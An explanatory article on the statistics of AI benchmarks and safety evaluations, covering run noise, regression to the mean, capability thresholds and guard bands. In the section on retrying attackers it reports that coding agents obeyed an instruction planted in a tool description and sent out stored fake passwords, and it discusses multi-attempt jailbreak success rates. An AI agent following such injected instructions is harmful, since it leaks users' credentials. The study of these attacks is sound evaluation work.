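Statisticians call results overdispersed when they vary more than independent coin flips would. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek model overdispersion in results from AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and Toolathlon, a test of agents that use software tools. They find that the usual methods rank the agents almost identically but substantially understate the uncertainty.

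Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, write out a model of the same kind. (Buran and Čadek are among the colleagues, so the two papers are not independent.) They tested whether ten models could rediscover 95 known security flaws, with four passes over each flaw in each of two set-ups. The model has three parts:

1. Each scanner has a strength and each flaw a difficulty. The difference between them, plus a constant, gives the log-odds that the scanner finds the flaw, and so a predicted detection rate, p.
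2. Each pairing of a scanner with a flaw gets its own detection rate, drawn at random from a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1) with an average of p.
3. The four passes are independent coin flips at that pairing's rate.

A number called κ controls how closely the pairings' rates cluster around p. When κ is small, the rates are scattered, and the four passes tend to succeed or fail together. The variance of the number of detections in n passes is

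n × p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)/(κ + 1))

so with an illustrative κ of 3, four passes have 1.75 times the variance that independent flips at rate p would have. (The paper's description of κ has the direction reversed, but its conclusion that passes are positively correlated is right.) The model predicted held-out results much better than one without the extra scatter, by 155 units of log predictive density with a standard error of about 21.

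The extra scatter belongs to a pairing of scanner and flaw, and the four passes share it, so it isn't evidence of more run noise. A scanner that happens to be good at spotting one flaw will probably still be good at it next week. A re-run on the same flaws would keep that advantage, and only new flaws would remove it. But if the passes agreed because they ran under the same temporary conditions, a re-run on another day would redraw the scatter. Four passes from one study can't separate these explanations. The model does show that strength and difficulty alone leave out a good deal of luck, which makes forecasts based on them too confident.

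### Why the split changes for a gap

Task selection can affect a single system's score more than run noise does, while run noise has the larger effect on the gap between two systems tested on the same tasks. A hard set of tasks lowers both scores, so its effect mostly cancels out of the difference. Each system's attempts are independent, so the run noise from both systems adds up in the gap.

Suppose two systems each have a between-task variance of 0.15 and a within-task variance of 0.05, so run noise is a quarter of each score's variance. If their success rates have a correlation of 0.9 across tasks, the variance of the difference in success rates is 2 × 0.15 × (1 − 0.9), or 0.03. The within-task variances add up to 0.10, so run noise accounts for 0.10/0.13, or 77%, of the variance in the gap between their scores. On 500 tasks, unlimited repetition would halve the standard error of the gap,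 from 1.6 points to 0.8, but would reduce the standard error of each score only from 2.0 points to 1.7.

Wang found this pattern in real results. For each of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, Wang had about 1,000 answers from each model. The task-sampling part of the standard error was typically less than half the run-noise part, so it made up less than a fifth of the gap's variance. For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, the task-sampling part was about a sixth of the run-noise part.

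The balance between run noise and task-sampling noise depends on temperature and on how similar the models are. On CRUXEval, which asks what short programs will do, run noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and task-sampling noise was larger at 0.2, though the total was about the same. Wang compared only models with fairly close scores, and two models with equal averages but different strengths would have more task-sampling noise in the difference between their scores.

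Re-running the same tasks is therefore a fairly good way to check a narrow lead between similar systems at ordinary temperatures, but a poor way to check whether their scores are inflated. Both scores can be three points too high because the tasks were easy, while the half-point gap between them is mostly random variation between runs.

Changing the scaffold, the software around a model, also redraws the luck in how well the two suit each other. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analyzed 22 agent benchmarks and found that fixed combinations of model and scaffold had reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994. When the same data were used to rank the models across scaffolds, reliability fell to between 0.148 and 0.841. An unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.1, because in most of their data each benchmark covered only two or three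 scaffolds. A scaffold affects the comparison between models only if it helps some more than others. A developer who claims to have the best model, and not just the best combination, has to repeat the test with other scaffolds.

### Measuring how much of a gap remains

An evaluator can measure regression to the mean directly by asking what share of the original gap is left in a re-run. A share of 1 means that all of it remained, 0 means that it disappeared, and a negative share means that the order reversed. The procedure is:

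1. Before seeing any scores, fix the selection rule, such as "the top two systems on each benchmark, if they are within two points". Decide whether the re-run will use the same tasks or new ones.
2. Re-run every system under the same conditions, including the ones that the rule did not select.
3. Fit a straight line that predicts the second scores from the first. Its slope is the share of a system's distance from the pool's average that remains.
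4. Add up the selected pairs' original gaps, then add up their gaps in the re-run, counting a gap as negative if the order reversed. Divide the second total by the first.
5. Compare the results of steps 3 and 4 with the share that the variance components predict.
6. Draw tasks at random with replacement, keeping all systems' results and all runs on each task drawn, and repeat the calculations. Do this thousands of times to find the margin of error. If the re-run used new tasks, redraw the two sets separately.

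The predicted share is the reliability r, but its value depends on which tasks the re-run uses. Let V be the variance of the systems' long-run averages over all possible tasks, T the task-sampling variance of one system's score, and E its run-noise variance. T leaves out the luck that all the systems share, since that moves the whole pool together. Then

predicted share on new tasks = V ÷ (V + T + E)

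predicted share on the same tasks = (V + T) ÷ (V + T + E)

T moves into the numerator because an advantage on these particular tasks persists for as long as the tasks do.

In the example with 500 tasks, T is 0.3 square points and E is 1.0. If the leading systems' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 1 point, V is 1. A system is then predicted to keep 57% of its lead over the group's average on the same tasks and 43% on new ones. If it starts 2 points above that average, it should be about 1.1 points above after a same-task re-run and 0.9 points above on new tasks. If the evaluator averaged infinitely many runs, E would be zero, and the system would keep its full lead on the same tasks but should still lose 23% of it on new ones.

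If the measured share is close to the prediction, regression is enough to explain the shrinkage. A much smaller share suggests that something else hurt the leaders' results, such as the loss of leaked answers or a memory limit that their methods exceed. A much larger share suggests that the noise estimates were too high.

In step 3, the evaluator should also fit a line to the close group alone, because a mixed field will have a slope near 1 even if the leaders' order is mostly luck. Choosing that group by first scores does not bias the slope if the relationship within the group is linear, but choosing it by second scores would. Redrawing the tasks in step 6 adds noise to the first scores, which lowers the recalculated slopes a little. Their average is therefore not a good estimate of the slope, but their spread is a reasonable guide to the margin of error.

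The calculation in step 4 pools many pairs because a single narrow gap is almost useless for estimating the share of a gap that remains in a re-run. If a lead of 0.4 points turns into a deficit of 1 point, the remaining share is −250%. With the variances above, the gap in a re-run on new tasks typically differs from its forecast by about 1.9 points. Estimating the share with a standard error of 25 percentage points would take about 60 unrelated pairs that started one point apart.

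### What the pool's average shows

Re-running every system also helps distinguish regression from a change in the test. Regression lowers high scores and raises low ones, so the average across all the systems should stay the same. A harder test or a tighter time limit usually lowers the average. The table shows the expected scores of five invented systems when regression removes half of each system's distance from the average, when the test becomes four points harder, and when both happen.

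| System | First score | Regression only | Harder test only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 76 | 74 | 72 |
| 2 | 76 | 75 | 72 | 71 |
| 3 | 74 | 74 | 70 | 70 |
| 4 | 72 | 73 | 68 | 69 |
| 5 | 70 | 72 | 66 | 68 |
| Average | 74 | 74 | 70 | 70 |

System 1's score falls in every case, and someone who re-ran only that system could not tell why. With all five scores, the change in the average shows how much the test's difficulty changed, and the change in the range shows how much regression there was. Regression halves the range from 8 points to 4, while the harder test leaves it unchanged.

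Real averages also move by chance. With the noise in the earlier example, the average of five systems would typically shift by only 0.6 points in a re-run on the same tasks, so a four-point fall would be strong evidence that conditions had changed. With 500 new tasks, the typical shift is about 2.4 points, because a harder set of tasks lowers every system's score at once, so the same fall is only weak evidence that the test changed. To reduce this shift, the evaluator needs more tasks, because adding systems barely helps.

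The check also fails if the pool consists of selected scores. Suppose each of five developers submits the best of ten runs, and a single run has a standard deviation of 1 point. On a re-run of the same tasks, the pool's average should fall by about 1.5 points even though the test hasn't changed. The check can also miss a real change in the test if it helps some systems and hurts others, leaving the average the same.

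### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured the retained share directly for narrow AI results. Xu and colleagues came closest when they chose winners on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. But they report the loss in points, which could be most of a small lead over the field or a minor part of a large one. Potamitis and colleagues report how often a leader wins on a single run, but not how much of its lead remains.

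*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) includes both kinds of re-run for the same 24 systems. Scores from different runs had a correlation of at least 0.98. Rankings on the public and held-out tasks had a Kendall correlation, which is based on how many pairs keep their order, of 0.88. The two measures use different scales, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that new tasks disturbed the results more. If scores follow a bell curve, a Kendall correlation of 0.88 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.98. The Kendall figure also means that about 6% of the 276 pairs of systems changed order, but the comparison does not show how much of the narrow gaps remained.

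In the ImageNet replication, the slope from old scores to new ones is approximately zero among the four leading models, so none of their original gaps remained. But four closely related models are too few to support a general figure.

Zhou's team has released the outcome of every run, so anyone could use one run to find neighboring models with close scores and the other four to measure how much of the gap between them remained. To estimate the regression on new tasks, one could pick the pairs using half the problems and measure their gaps on the other half. The 16 models form only 15 neighboring pairs, all tested on the same 99 problems, so a precise estimate would require records from many more benchmarks.

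## Whether the average is the right target for safety tests near a threshold

Every method described so far aims to estimate a system's long-run average. Some safety researchers disagree that this is what an evaluator wants to know. If a model breaks into a practice network in one attempt out of ten, 10% is an accurate average, but people who defend real networks may care more that it can break in at all.

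The disagreement matters most for pass-or-fail results, because luck can easily decide them when the score is close to the limit, as with the earlier score of 52% against a limit of 50%.

### The average or the occasional success

Those who favor the average argue that one lucky run doesn't show that a model has a capability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that evaluators can't test directly whether a model would help an amateur build a bioweapon, so they may use a stand-in, such as a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. A model that knows nothing can pass a short test of this kind by guessing. If the test has ten questions with four options each and the pass mark is half, such a model will pass about 8% of the time. If ten such models take the test, the chance that at least one passes is 56%. False alarms can also delay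 a release, shut out security researchers with good reasons to use the model, and make people slower to respond to the next alarm.

The opposing view concerns tasks that nobody completes by guessing. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a system that completes such a task has the capability, even if it failed on other attempts. Test results therefore set a lower bound on what a system can do. On this view, failures count for little because a better prompt or another attempt might have succeeded.

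Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, turn this into a mathematical model. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and estimate a system's danger as the highest level that any test detects. If the true level is T and the tests detect danger at a rate r(u) at level u, then

chance that the estimate is y or lower = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y to T

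For example, if the detection rate is 0.5 per level throughout, the probability that the estimate falls short by more than two levels is e⁻¹, or about 37%.

Picking the highest of many noisy results makes the estimate too high on a leaderboard, but too low under Bova and colleagues' assumption that a system always fails tests above its true level. That assumption is reasonable for a long network attack but wrong for a short multiple-choice test. One success therefore deserves less weight when luck alone could have produced it.

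The costs of the two mistakes also differ, but this doesn't by itself require a different target. A safety team that wants to keep its expected losses low should add safeguards when

chance that the model is over the limit > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the team should apply safeguards whenever the chance that a model is over the limit exceeds 10%. The model that scored 52% had a 46% chance of being over the limit even when comparable systems averaged only 40%, so it would get the safeguards. The team still estimates the average but requires stronger evidence before it clears a model. Retries are a better reason to abandon the average, because they change which quantity determines the harm.

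### When attackers can retry

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on attacks that get language models to give harmful answers, applies this to a method that makes 392 attempts per request. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one succeeds 98% of the time. According to the paper, comparing this figure with another attack's single-attempt success rate is like comparing the two-year survival of treated patients with the three-year survival of untreated ones.

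Real systems are less random than the formula assumes. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 212 tasks that each contained a trap. In one, the description of a software tool contained an instruction to send the tool the computer's stored settings, which included fake passwords. A program checked whether the passwords had reached the tool's server. Each task also had a matching harmless version, and the researchers counted a task only if the agent completed the harmless version on all four runs, because an agent could otherwise look safe when it just couldn't do the work.

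The study tested 11 models with up to five scaffolds each and ran every task four times. On a single run, agents caused harm in 46.0% of cases. The share of cases with harm on at least one run rose to 51.0% over two runs, 53.4% over three and 55.0% over four. If every case had carried the same independent 46% risk on each run, about 91% would have had harm within four runs. The actual figure was much lower because in 82% of cases the agent caused harm either on all four runs or on none.

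These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Harm on a single run (%) | Harm on at least one of four runs (%) | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 16.6 | 25.0 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.1 | 25.4 | 0.64 |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.5 | 47.6 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 59.0 | 73.8 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.9 | 67.4 | 0.85 |

The choice of measure can reverse a narrow comparison without any change in luck. Qwen3.7-Max was 0.9 points safer than GPT-5.5 on a single run but 6.4 points more dangerous over four runs, though this isn't a strict paired comparison because the two models' eligible tasks and scaffolds differed somewhat. The measure can also determine whether a model passes a safety test. If a regulator set a limit of 40%, GLM-5.3 would pass on its single-run rate and fail on its four-run rate. Even if both rates repeated closely on the same tasks,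 the regulator would still have to choose between them.

A real attacker would also change the attack between attempts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations go wrong, notes that near-identical attempts, independent variants and attacks that adapt to earlier failures give different success-rate curves. It recommends fixing the number of attempts in advance and reporting the success rate at each stage. An evaluator who chooses the number afterwards can pick one that gives the preferred verdict.

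*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) offers some evidence that results change little between repeated runs. It ran 60 attack cases three times, with two cases from each of 30 risk categories. In 16 categories, the number of successful attacks was the same on all three runs. If every attack were a fair coin flip, only about five categories would match like this. The number varied by at most one in 27 categories, but this is weaker evidence because the number can only be zero, one or two, and coin flips would produce the same result in about 22 categories.

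### Concluding that a capability is absent

Luck can hide a capability as well as exaggerate one. A model with a true success rate of 10% fails ten attempts in a row 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Ten failures are therefore weak evidence that a model can't do the task.

After zero successes in n independent attempts, the highest success rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. Ten failures leave room for a rate of 26%, and 100 failures for about 3%. Getting the bound down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

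A score of zero is also the lowest possible, so regression to the mean raises the forecast. If comparable models average 4% and the reliability r is 0.8, Kelley's equation gives an expected re-run score of 0.8%. A model with a clean record may therefore still succeed on the next test.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) treats the problem as a one-sided test. The evaluator chooses a limit for the success rate and calculates how likely so few successes would be if the true rate were at that limit. If the probability is 5% or less, the evaluator can conclude that the true rate is below the limit. The table applies this test to an illustrative limit of a 5% success rate.

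| Successes allowed | Attempts needed | Chance of clearing a model whose true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |

In every row, a model with a true rate of 5% has at most a 5% chance of being wrongly cleared. The longer tests are more likely to clear a model whose true rate is well below the limit. With only 59 attempts, such a model fails almost half the time because a single success is enough to fail the test.

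Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose checking the evidence after every attempt, which needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. Their procedure tracks how many times more likely the results are under a low success rate than under a higher one. Suppose the two rates are 1% and 5%, and the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of clearing a model whose true rate is 5% and a 20% chance of not clearing one whose true rate is 1%. Each failed attempt then multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.95, and each success multiplies it by 0.01/0.05. The evaluator clears the model when the ratio reaches 16, which takes 68 failed attempts if there are no successes, and about 39 more for each success. The evaluator stops without clearing the model if the ratio falls below about 0.21, which happens if either of the first two attempts succeeds.

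Testing for several dangers requires a stricter standard for each, since every test is another chance to clear a model wrongly. With ten capabilities, the simplest correction cuts the permitted error for each from 5% to 0.5%. Clearing a model would then take 104 attempts per capability without a success, instead of 59. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited claims that a capability was absent rested on too few trials for the policies they were meant to support.

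Their test also assumes independent trials. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, four runs of the same task usually had the same outcome, so repeats of a task can't count as independent trials.

Even a large test with no failures is weak evidence that a system never causes a very rare harm. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the most that a single test result can change a reasonable person's beliefs. A simplified version compares a system that never causes a harm with one that causes it at a rate p. If n tests produce no harm, they multiply the odds in favor of the harmless system by 1/(1 − p)^n. With 500 tests, this factor is about 150 for a rate of 1%, but only 1.6 for a rate of 0.1%. For a rate of one in 100,000, the odds barely change. The paper audited eight sets of safety tests and found them large enough for frequent harms but several orders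 of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones.

A clean safety record can be strong evidence even though it contains no successes, but an evaluator has to say which success rate it rules out.

### Three of ten, then six of ten

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests whether models can attack simulated company networks from start to finish. One simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps that would take human experts an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on such attacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the passage quoted in Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had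 succeeded in 6 of 10.

The increase from three to six could easily be chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a probability of about 0.37 that two equally good checkpoints would differ by at least this much. The later checkpoint would have needed nine successes to bring the probability below 0.05. Taken separately, 3 of 10 is compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%, and 6 of 10 with a rate from 26% to 88%. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, evaluators would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

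The May result can't show whether the April score was lucky or unlucky, because the two checkpoints are different systems. AISI takes the new results as a sign that later versions of a model can be noticeably more capable. The scores on The Last Ones alone are weak support for that, but the newer checkpoint was also the first model to solve a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

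Someone who only wants to know whether the model can take over the network would reach the same conclusion from either score. An attacker with five independent attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time at a 30% success rate, and 99% of the time at 60%. But testers still need enough attempts to detect the capability. If AISI had stopped after three attempts in April, a model with a 30% success rate would have failed all three about a third of the time.

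All ten attempts were on the same network, so they show little about how the model would do on a different one. The simulations also lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms. A takeover there shows that the model can carry out a long attack, but not how often it would succeed against a well-defended company.

### Verdicts close to a limit

Factories have long made decisions of this kind. A supplier's process often has to reach a score of 1.33 on an index called C_pk, which is the distance from the average part to the nearest tolerance limit, divided by three standard deviations. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, show that with n measured parts,

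chance of approval ≈ Φ(√n × (true index − limit) ÷ σ)

where Φ is the bell-curve share used earlier and σ is about 1 at this limit.

A process exactly at the limit has a 50% chance of approval however many parts the inspector measures. More measurements make the estimate more precise, but half of the estimates still fall on each side of the limit. The extra measurements help with processes slightly away from the limit. One whose true index is 0.1 above it gets approval 71% of the time with 32 parts and 98% of the time with 400. The 50% chance at the limit is also less worrying than it sounds, since a process there is hardly better than one just below it.

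Jiang and Yang then examined 880 dimensions of manufactured parts, each with 32 measurements. They redrew each set of measurements 5,000 times and counted how often the verdict changed. Most verdicts almost never changed, but for 7.8% of the dimensions the less common verdict came up in more than 20% of redraws. Nearly all the instability was close to the limit. Redrawing treats each observed score as the true one, so these figures probably understate how often a real repeat would reverse a borderline verdict. With no other information about the process, a 20% rate in the redraws corresponds to about 28% in a new test.

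*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) applied a threshold rule to AI models' knowledge of Australian medical rules, such as which vaccines the government funds. Before running any model, Epstein planned to test whether the best one measurably failed or cleared a 90% standard. Either verdict required the whole 95% interval to be on one side of 90%. If the interval crossed 90%, the rule was to add more questions.

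GPT-6 Astra Pro came first with 127 of 137 correct (92.7%, interval 87.1% to 96.0%). Epstein had raised the limit to 95% after seeing earlier results, arguing that one error in ten is too many in medicine. Moving a limit after seeing scores can determine the verdict, though here the interval includes both the old and new limits. The model's score is also the highest of 28 noisy estimates, and Epstein acknowledges that his rule doesn't correct for that.

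Mistakes in the answer key can also change the verdict. Epstein found that one of his answers was out of date, and correcting it raised the leader's score from 126 to 127. If two of those 127 answers were wrong, the whole interval would fall below 95% and the model would fail. To pass, it would need at least 136 of 137. At its current score, a test of about 350 questions would be enough to show that it falls short of 95%.

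### Guard bands

Measurement standards deal with borderline results by adding a margin, called a guard band. Jiang and Yang cite ISO 14253-1, a standard for checking parts against their specifications, which adjusts the acceptance zone for measurement uncertainty. Their own margin is 1.645 times the standard error, because only 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its center. With 32 parts the margin is 0.29, so a process needs a measured index of 1.62 to pass a limit of 1.33.

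For a dangerous capability, a safety team subtracts the margin from the limit. Suppose the team will clear a model only if its true success rate is under 50%, and it tests the model on about 625 tasks, which gives a standard error of 2 points. The margin is 1.645 × 2, or about 3.3 points, so the team clears only models that score below 46.7%. The table shows how this changes the chance of clearance.

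| Model's long-run success rate | Cleared if it scores below 50% | Cleared if it scores below 46.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | over 99% | 91% |
| 46.7% | 95% | 50% |
| 48% | 84% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 52% | 16% | under 1% |

The guard band moves the point at which a model has an even chance of clearance from 50% to 46.7%, where a mistake means extra safeguards for a model that didn't need them. A model at 48% is under the limit but has only a 26% chance of clearance. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and a team that considers them equally bad has no reason to add a guard band. The team also chooses the 5% chance of clearing a model exactly at the limit. If it can tolerate 10%, the margin shrinks to 2.6 points.

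With more testing, the team can use a smaller margin and hold back fewer models that are actually below the limit. With the 100 tasks in the earlier example, the standard error was 5 points, so the margin would be 8.2 points and the team could clear only models that scored below 41.8%. A model at 52% would be far from clearance but too close to the limit for the team to say confidently that it was over. The team could run more tasks or treat the model as over the limit in the meantime.

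A guard band of this size covers only the noise that the standard error measures. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that developers who claim a model can't do something dangerous need a large margin, because people may later improve the model with better scaffolds. The Google DeepMind paper adds that evaluators can't run their tests constantly, so a model under development may gain capabilities between tests. Adding more tasks reduces neither problem, so a cautious team should allow at least 3.3 points.

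### Retrying until a pass

Any limit becomes weaker if a developer can retest a model after it fails. A model with an even chance of passing each test has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three tries (1 − 0.5³). Retesting also weakens the guard band, which gives a model exactly at the limit a 5% chance of clearance on one test but a 14% chance over three.

Allowing retries does more damage when a system should fail. Suppose a model is far enough over the limit that it passes only 10% of the time. With three tries, it passes at least once 27% of the time. If the result were instead the average of all three tests, and each test used new tasks, the model would pass only about 1.3% of the time. Both methods use three tests, but the average also counts the bad results.

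A developer can have legitimate reasons to repeat a run, such as a server crash. Feng and colleagues repeated runs that hit connection errors or timed out, and kept one usable result for each planned run. Repeating failed runs is much safer than repeating runs with unwelcome verdicts, but it can still cause bias if harmful runs are more likely to crash.

Adding questions until an interval clears the limit is a milder form of retrying. Epstein acknowledges this weakness in his rule, which sets no maximum number of questions. Fixing the total in advance would solve the problem, as would using a procedure designed for repeated checks, such as Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's.

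### Fixes that appear to work

A safety team that patches a model after a bad result will probably see a better result on the next test, even if the patch does nothing. If the team credits the patch with that improvement, it commits the regression fallacy.

Suppose a system gives a harmful answer to 5% of test requests in the long run. The team tests it on 100 requests and flags it if it fails nine or more. The system gets flagged about 6% of the time, and when it does, the average number of failures is 9.7. The team then applies a patch that has no effect and tests the system on 100 new requests. The team should expect five failures. The patch seems to have cut failures almost in half, and the system has a 94% chance of passing the retest.

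Retesting the unpatched system at the same time would expose the error, because that system should also average about five failures. The team should compare the two new results and leave out the earlier one that prompted the patch. Detecting a real improvement may still take a lot of testing. If a patch lowered the failure rate from 5% to 2.5%, the team would need about 900 requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

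Not every improvement is due to regression. If the flagged system had one failure or none on its retest, regression alone would be an unlikely explanation, since a system with a 5% failure rate does that well less than 4% of the time. The expected improvement also depends on the reference group. If similar systems have failure rates around 10%, a result of 9.7 failures isn't unusually bad, and the team shouldn't expect it to improve unless the patch works.

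### Acting under uncertainty

Developers sometimes assign a risk level without clear evidence that a model has reached it. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs, as High risk for biology and chemistry. High is the lower of the two main risk levels in the company's safety framework, below Critical. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that the company chose the rating as a precaution.

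A developer that can't rule out a danger is in roughly the same position as an evaluator whose interval crosses the limit. Taking precautions at that point puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the model is safe, as a guard band does. But a guard band has a stated size, so outsiders can check whether a developer has kept to it. A precautionary rating with no stated probability leaves more to judgment, so a developer under commercial pressure could apply it less strictly to the next model.

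Regression to the mean makes it misleading to judge such ratings by how often later tests find less danger than the first ones did. If a developer raises its safeguards whenever a model scores unusually high for its group, the retest scores will be lower on average, even if every decision was sensible given what was at stake and what the developer knew at the time.

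## How a narrow result should be reported

An evaluator can publish a narrow result as raw scores with an interval, as scores adjusted for luck, as a tier of systems that the test couldn't separate, or as a fresh run that replaces the first. These reports can leave readers with very different impressions of the same comparison. The table shows all four for the earlier example, in which system A solved 71.2% of 500 tasks and system B solved 70.0%. The adjusted version assumes that true gaps between comparable systems center on zero with a typical spread of 1 point, and the results of the fresh run are invented.

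| Kind of report | Wording for A and B |
|---|---|
| Raw scores with an interval | A solved 71.2% and B 70.0%. A leads by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from B ahead by 2.2 to A ahead by 4.6. |
| Adjusted score | On new tasks of the same kind, expect A to lead by about 0.3 points. |
| Tier | A and B share the top tier, because 500 tasks are too few to put them in order. |
| Fresh run as the headline | On 500 new tasks, A solved 69.4% and B 70.2%. B leads by 0.8 points, with a 95% interval from A ahead by 2.6 to B ahead by 4.2. |

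Every report should include the raw scores, since they record what happened and anyone can recount them. A lead should be judged by the interval for the gap between the two systems. If A had led by 4 points with the same paired standard error of 1.7, the lead would have been statistically significant even though the systems' separate intervals overlapped, each extending about 4 points either way.

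Many readers will mistakenly expect a raw lead of 1.2 points to recur in the next test. Grouping systems into tiers avoids that mistake but creates a new cutoff. When Xu and colleagues formed tiers on SWE-bench Verified, the top tier had 13 entries if each system's range of ranks covered 80% of the draws, 15 at 90% and 24 at 95%. At 80%, the 14th entry, just outside the tier, may be as hard to tell from the 13th as the 13th is from the 12th. Tiers are useful for drawing up a shortlist, as long as readers don't treat narrowly making the top tier as an achievement.

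### Where shrinkage comes from

The adjusted figure comes from shrinkage, which moves a score toward the average of its reference group in proportion to the score's noise. The simplest version is Kelley's equation, m + r(x − m), where x is the observed score, m is the group's average and r is the reliability. Stigler (1990) traces it to Kelley's work on ability tests in 1923. Kelley treated m and r as known, but statisticians later worked out how to estimate the amount of shrinkage from the scores themselves.

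The estimate relies on the fact that observed scores are more spread out than the long-run averages behind them, because luck adds to the real differences. According to Stigler, this observation seems to have prompted Charles Stein's original paper on the subject in 1956. In 1961, Willard James and Stein published a simple rule for k scores with the same standard error, s:

adjusted score = m + (1 − (k − 2)s² ÷ S) × (x − m)

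Here m is any guess made in advance, and S is the sum of the squared distances between the scores and m. If the scores vary only slightly more than they would by luck alone, S is small and the rule moves each score most of the way to m. If the systems differ widely, S is large and the rule hardly moves the scores.

James and Stein proved that, with three or more scores, the rule has a smaller expected total squared error than the raw scores, whatever the true averages are. The proof assumes independent noise that follows a bell curve, but the systems need not have anything in common.

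Stigler explains this result with Galton's two directions of regression. On a graph of each system's long-run average against its score, using the raw score as the estimate amounts to using the line that predicts scores from averages. An evaluator needs the line that predicts averages from scores, which is flatter. The James–Stein rule estimates this flatter line. A straight line can pass exactly through any two points, so the rule can improve on raw scores only when there are at least three systems.

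### Eighteen baseball players

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, tried the method on batting averages, the share of a player's turns at bat that produce a hit. They predicted the rest-of-season averages of 18 players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season. They chose Roberto Clemente, a known star, because an unusually good player should be a hard case for the method. The other 17 were all the players listed with 45 at-bats in either of two issues of the *New York Times*.

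Efron and Morris set m to the 18 players' own average, .265, rather than guessing it. This changes k − 2 in the formula to k − 3, or 15. After a transformation that made the noise about equal for every player, S was about 19 times the noise variance, compared with about 17 expected from luck alone. The formula therefore removed 15/19, or 79%, of each player's distance from the average.

| Player | First 45 at-bats | Adjusted estimate | Rest of season |
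|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Howard | .356 | .281 | .276 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .222 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

Across all 18 players, the adjustment cut the total squared error on the transformed scale from 17.56 to 5.01. The adjusted estimate was more accurate than the raw average for 15 players. Clemente was one of the three exceptions, because his raw average was .054 too high and his adjusted estimate was .056 too low.

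The theorem guarantees a smaller total error, but not a smaller error for each player. Efron and Morris therefore also tried limiting how far the formula could move any player's estimate. A loose limit raised Clemente's estimate to .334 and reduced the total error to about 4.5. A tighter limit raised his estimate to .351, very close to his real average, but increased the total error to about 5.8. The tighter limit also left Munson's estimate at .218 after his bad start, though he went on to hit .316.

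### What happens to gaps and ranks

Shrinking equally noisy scores toward the same average narrows the gaps but, as with regression itself, keeps the order. For A and B, an evaluator can shrink the gap directly. With true gaps that typically spread by 1 point around zero, their variance is 1, and the noise variance is 1.72², or 2.96. The reliability of the gap is 1/(1 + 2.96), or about 0.25, so the expected gap on new tasks is 0.25 × 1.2, or 0.3 points. The answer depends heavily on the assumed spread:

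| Typical spread of true gaps (points) | Share of the gap kept | Expected gap (points) | Chance that A is really better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 0.1 | 58% |
| 1 | 25% | 0.3 | 64% |
| 2 | 57% | 0.7 | 70% |
| 4 | 84% | 1.0 | 74% |

One gap contains too little information to estimate this spread reliably, so the evaluator needs results from other comparable pairs. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) gives a formula that can estimate the spread from as few as two scores by subtracting the variance expected from noise. For A and B, that variance is larger than the variance between their scores, so the formula sets the spread to zero and gives both systems the same estimate, 70.6%.

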